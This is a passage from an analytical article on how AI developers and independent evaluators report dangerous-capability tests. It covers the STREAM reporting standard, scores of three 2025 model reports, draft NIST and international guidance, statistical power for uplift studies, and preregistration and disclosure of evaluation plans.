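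| Score thresholds | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | The score ranges, the reasons for them, and whether the evaluator set them before the test |
| Overall conclusion | Which results would have changed it | Whether the developer registered this beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party |

Evaluators can meet the uncertainty criterion with intervals of very different widths. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval of about five percentage points either way. That width matches the variation between runs given in another example. If the test had 48 questions and the evaluator treated them as a sample of all similar questions, the interval could be as wide as 14 points either way. STREAM doesn't specify which interval to report. The choice corresponds to the distinction in NIST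 AI 800-3 between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

STREAM handles repeated attempts better. In another example, the evaluator generates five responses to each question and keeps the best, then allows up to three more tries at questions with low scores. If each response had an independent 20% chance of being right, the model would score 67% with five tries and 83% with eight. A reader who knows the procedure can see that neither figure is the single-attempt success rate.

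One example of how to report alternative setups is less helpful because it changes the budget and the number of attempts together. The invented model scores 52.6% with extra supporting software, and 63.7% with the same software, a larger budget and the best of five attempts. Readers can't tell how much each change contributed to the 11-point gain.

The most useful example is a decision rule that the invented developer registers with the UK and US government institutes before testing. The developer will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five warning signs appear. Readers can calculate the rule's error rates under different assumptions. Suppose the signs are independent. If each has a 5% chance of appearing for a harmless model, the rule would give a false alarm about 0.1% of the time. If each has a 50% chance of appearing for a dangerous model, it would miss half of all dangerous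 models. A reviewer who saw the plan could point out this imbalance before anyone had results to defend.

### How three reports from 2025 scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scored three of the most detailed model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three were published before STREAM existed, so the scores don't show whether the developers tried to follow it.

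At most 23 of the 28 criteria can apply to a single evaluation, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. If each criterion is judged by the best example in any of the reports, the three companies together at least partly met 16 of 23 and fully met 8.

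None of the companies met the other seven standards. They gave no example questions, no full account of elicitation and no concrete description of the results that would have changed their conclusions. Without the last two, readers can't tell whether a company reported the setup that happened to give the most favorable result, or decided what a score meant after seeing it.

All three companies used versions of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave labeled confidence intervals for it. However, it left out the human expert scores that the other two included. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

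The choice of question format can change how two models compare. OpenAI tested o3 and the older o1 on a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, and both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader who saw only the first comparison might have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation to use the harder format, because SecureBio published it after OpenAI's report.

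Two analysts independently scored most of the evaluations, and all three authors then resolved disagreements and invited the companies to comment. Only one analyst initially assessed the Gemini report. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that others could reasonably score some items differently, and that three reports may not represent the industry. They also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time.

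Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for newer reports. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a system that collects published results and tracks how completely evaluators report them, but the system does not judge whether a score is safe or find unpublished attempts. The 2026 reports discussed earlier still have gaps. For example, OpenAI did not report how many attempts were behind its main capture-the-flag score in July.

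### Other standards, and which are binding

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments by March 31, 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide for voluntary use. The guide still seems to be a draft.

In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University objected that the draft presents the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to ask evaluators to report how much the results for each task vary between runs. Readers could then distinguish a model that always fails the same 30% of tasks from one that has a 30% chance of failing each task.

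The Princeton researchers ran each task five times in their study of 14 models. That is enough to show a broad pattern across many tasks, but too few runs to measure the success rate on any one task precisely. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a success rate as low as 55%. The researchers also argue that a single run can't establish reliable capability. Reliability matters for a product that has to work every time, but an unreliable model can still be dangerous.

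In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which comprises government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published a guide for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* covers automated tests but not uplift studies or the interpretation of results. Its most useful advice is to develop the setup on one group of questions and calculate the final score on another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It also advises evaluators to record every setting they tried or discarded.

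Keeping some questions for the final score prevents the evaluator from reporting a lucky setup, but it makes the result of a small test less precise. If a test has 48 questions and the evaluator keeps 12 for the final score, a model that fails all 12 could still have a success rate of up to 22% on similar questions. If it had failed all 48, the limit would be 6%. The guide describes its percentages as only a rule of thumb. For a small set of dangerous tasks, it may be better to choose the setup on other tasks and save every dangerous task for the final test.

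The guide also recommends trying a test on an exploratory set, typically of two to five questions, and investigating if the results differ substantially from the developer's published scores. With so few questions, large differences often occur by chance. A model with a true score of 60% would get two or fewer of five questions right 32% of the time. An evaluator who looks for faults only when a score is surprising will also tend to get results closer to the developer's.

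SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard mainly about independence that it helped to write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio discloses its funding, accepts no payment that depends on the results, and keeps control of its methods and public reports. It lists the evaluations it ran and their settings, describes its access to the model, and states whether that access was sufficient. The list would help readers notice a missing evaluation, but the practices SecureBio describes don't include fixing the number of runs or the analysis in advance.

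All these standards are voluntary. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to being binding. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but the EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them either way. According to the International Network, the Code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test is sound), external validity (its results apply to real conditions) and reproducibility (other people can repeat it).

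The reproducibility requirement could be a strong check if regulators enforce it. A new run with a fixed number of trials would tend to correct a score that was too high or too low by luck, whether from choosing a setup or from stopping early. But someone has to do the new run, and it may come after the developer has released the model.

US policy is less settled. In August 2026, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had not released the text when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared the following month. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on a draft guide to uplift studies by February 22. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

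### What a reader could detect

The table compares how well four of these standards would expose the practices described earlier. The last row covers the framework for uplift studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, who recommend preregistration.

| Standard | Extra attempts | A selected setup | An unplanned analysis | An early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| International Network | Yes, from the evaluator's records | Yes, from the evaluator's records | Partly | No |
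| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Not reliably | Partly | Not reliably | No |
| Uplift framework | Yes, with access to the plan | Yes, with access to the plan | Yes, with access to the plan | Yes, if the plan fixes the sample size |

STREAM only partly covers the selection of a setup. Evaluators must describe the final setup in detail and report any major variations they tested, such as different tools or safeguards, or state that they tested none. They need not list every setup they rejected, so an evaluator who tried ten prompts could get full credit after describing only the best.

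The International Network's guide covers this better. It recommends that evaluators record what they discarded and label each run as debugging, development or final. But the guide is mostly about keeping these records and doesn't require evaluators to publish all of them. An evaluator could also relabel a disappointing final run as a debugging run unless the software locked the label when the run began. The guide mentions preregistration only in its glossary, which calls it best practice for AI evaluations.

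Early stopping is the hardest to detect because the published record can look exactly like that of a properly planned test. Two successes in 124 attempts support a claim that the success rate is below 5% if the evaluator planned 124 attempts from the start, but not if the evaluator planned 59 and extended the test twice, as in the earlier example. A reader could not tell which happened, even with full details of the questions, runs, prompts and confidence interval.

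An evaluator could resolve most of this uncertainty by reporting how many runs it planned, how many it started, how many it counted and why it stopped. If these four items were added to STREAM, reporting them would take a sentence or two per evaluation. They would also explain harmless gaps, such as the one left when an infrastructure fault ended a run of GPT-6 Astra.

Readers still have to trust the evaluator to report runs honestly. An independent reviewer could check the reported number of runs against the model hosting service's logs, which would include failed and discarded runs. A review of only the files the developer selected could miss those runs.

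### What 95% power would cost an uplift study

Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as a ratio, U, of people's average performance with the model to their performance without it. They recommend comparing people alone, the model alone and people with the model. Comparing the last two shows whether people contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answers.

If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model gives people an ability they lacked. But a small study can easily produce an infinite ratio by chance. Suppose there are 25 people in each arm, the true success rate is 5% in both, and the model has no effect. There is a 20% chance that nobody will succeed without the model and at least one person will succeed with it. Evaluators should therefore report an interval for the ratio even when the control group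 has no successes.

Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that a study should have 95% power to detect. The table shows about how many people a study would need to detect this and smaller effects with that power if 6% succeed without the model, which is roughly the rate in Active Site's laboratory trial. The estimates are for a one-sided exact test at the 0.05 level.

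| Smallest effect of concern | People per arm for 80% power | People per arm for 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold (6% to 30%) | 40 | 60 |
| Threefold (6% to 18%) | 110 | 170 |
| Twofold (6% to 12%) | 310 | 520 |
| 1.5-fold (6% to 9%) | 1,000 | 1,700 |

The choice of effect size matters far more than the choice between 80% and 95% power. A study designed to detect a fivefold uplift would need about 120 people, fewer than the 153 in Active Site's trial, but it would detect a doubling only about one time in five. Detecting a doubling reliably would take about 1,040 people. At the laboratory trial's average of $12,400 per participant, that would cost about $13 million. The real cost should be lower, because most of a trial's costs are fixed, but it would still be hard to recruit so many novices and supervise them in a laboratory.

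Studies that score written plans need fewer people, because a score carries more information than a pass or fail. To detect a rise of half a standard deviation, a study needs about 87 people per arm for 95% power, or about 50 for 80% power. Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview, which compared groups of 12 and six people, had 95% power only for effects of about 1.7 standard deviations or more.

Another advantage of requiring 95% power is that every non-significant result rules out the smallest effect of concern. In a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, a non-significant estimate lies less than 1.645 standard errors above zero. Its upper 95% limit is 1.645 standard errors higher, so that limit is less than 3.29 standard errors above zero. With 95% power, the smallest effect of concern is exactly 3.29 standard errors, which is always above the limit. With 80% power, it is only about 2.49 standard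 errors, and a non-significant result can leave open an effect up to a third larger than that.

This works only if the planners correctly predict how much the results will vary. Active Site planned for 90% power and still couldn't rule out a doubling, partly because so few participants succeeded. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test after a non-significant result, because it relies on the actual data rather than the planners' predictions. They also recommend reporting raw p-values alongside corrected ones. If OpenAI had done this, its readers would have had the figure for total accuracy that its 2024 footnote left out.

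### Information hazards, short access and public plans

Fuller disclosure could reveal details that help an attacker. Under tiered disclosure, the public therefore gets the main results and trusted reviewers get the rest. STREAM lets a developer withhold sensitive details if it shares them with an independent third party, such as a government institute, and includes that party's confirmation in the report. SecureBio withholds hazardous material and lets developers ask it to redact confidential business information, but not unfavorable results. It also states whether the redactions affect its conclusions.

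The risk of helping someone make a weapon is a weak reason to withhold most of the statistics discussed here. Publishing the planned number of attempts, the number of rejected setups or the date of the analysis plan would give no such help. Active Site publicly preregistered its trial, which used harmless substitutes for dangerous work. Prompts that get past a model's safeguards are more sensitive, but a developer could publish how many it tried and show the prompts only to a reviewer.

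SecureBio reports only overall scores so that developers can't train their models to do better on particular tasks. But this means readers can't see whether a model failed the same few tasks every time, or calculate how much related tasks reduce the effective sample size. A reviewer with the results for each task could calculate this reduction and publish a corrected interval.

A more practical objection is that an evaluator with a week can't spend several days negotiating an analysis plan. SecureBio, for example, had access to two early versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. McCaslin and colleagues report that some companies have left only hours or days between an evaluation and release, which is why STREAM requires developers to disclose how long their teams had to interpret the results.

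But most of that work can happen before access begins. The International Network defines preregistration as agreeing on the experiments, and even on draft reports of the results, before setting up the model for testing. An evaluator could write one plan for a standard set of automated tests and reuse it for each new model, recording any changes. A short access period is also less of a problem for automated tests than for human trials, because an evaluator with enough money can run many attempts in parallel.

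Large human trials take longer than a week. For new versions of a model, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to earlier human trials, and running a new trial when the prediction is worrying. Too few large trials exist for this to work well yet. A regression that gives a separate weight to each of five benchmarks could fit the results of five trials perfectly and still fail to predict the sixth. The prediction would also stop rising once models reached the maximum benchmark scores, even if their real uplift kept growing.

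Publishing a plan's tasks and passing score in advance creates a different risk, because a developer can then train the model on similar tasks or keep adjusting it until it scores just below a threshold. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and compares a model's scores on these with its scores on the tasks it shares. When there are few tasks, this comparison detects only large differences. With 30 private tasks and 100 shared ones, each attempted once, the gap would have to be about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant.

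Sealed registration records a plan before testing without making it public. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government institutes keep preregistered plans in a restricted archive and review the methods before data collection begins. An evaluator could also publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that would change if anyone altered the document, and reveal the plan after testing. In either case, the registry has to disclose how many plans the evaluator filed. Otherwise the evaluator could file ten and reveal only the one that suited the results. Someone also has to compare the plan with the final report, as the retracted psychology paper on replication showed.

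Developers may still object that no plan can anticipate every result and that release decisions need judgment, which Reed and colleagues accept. They suggest that developers publicly register what kinds of evidence would indicate higher risk than expected, without promising to follow a fixed rule. A developer could then change its interpretation, but it would have to explain the change to readers who had seen the original plan.
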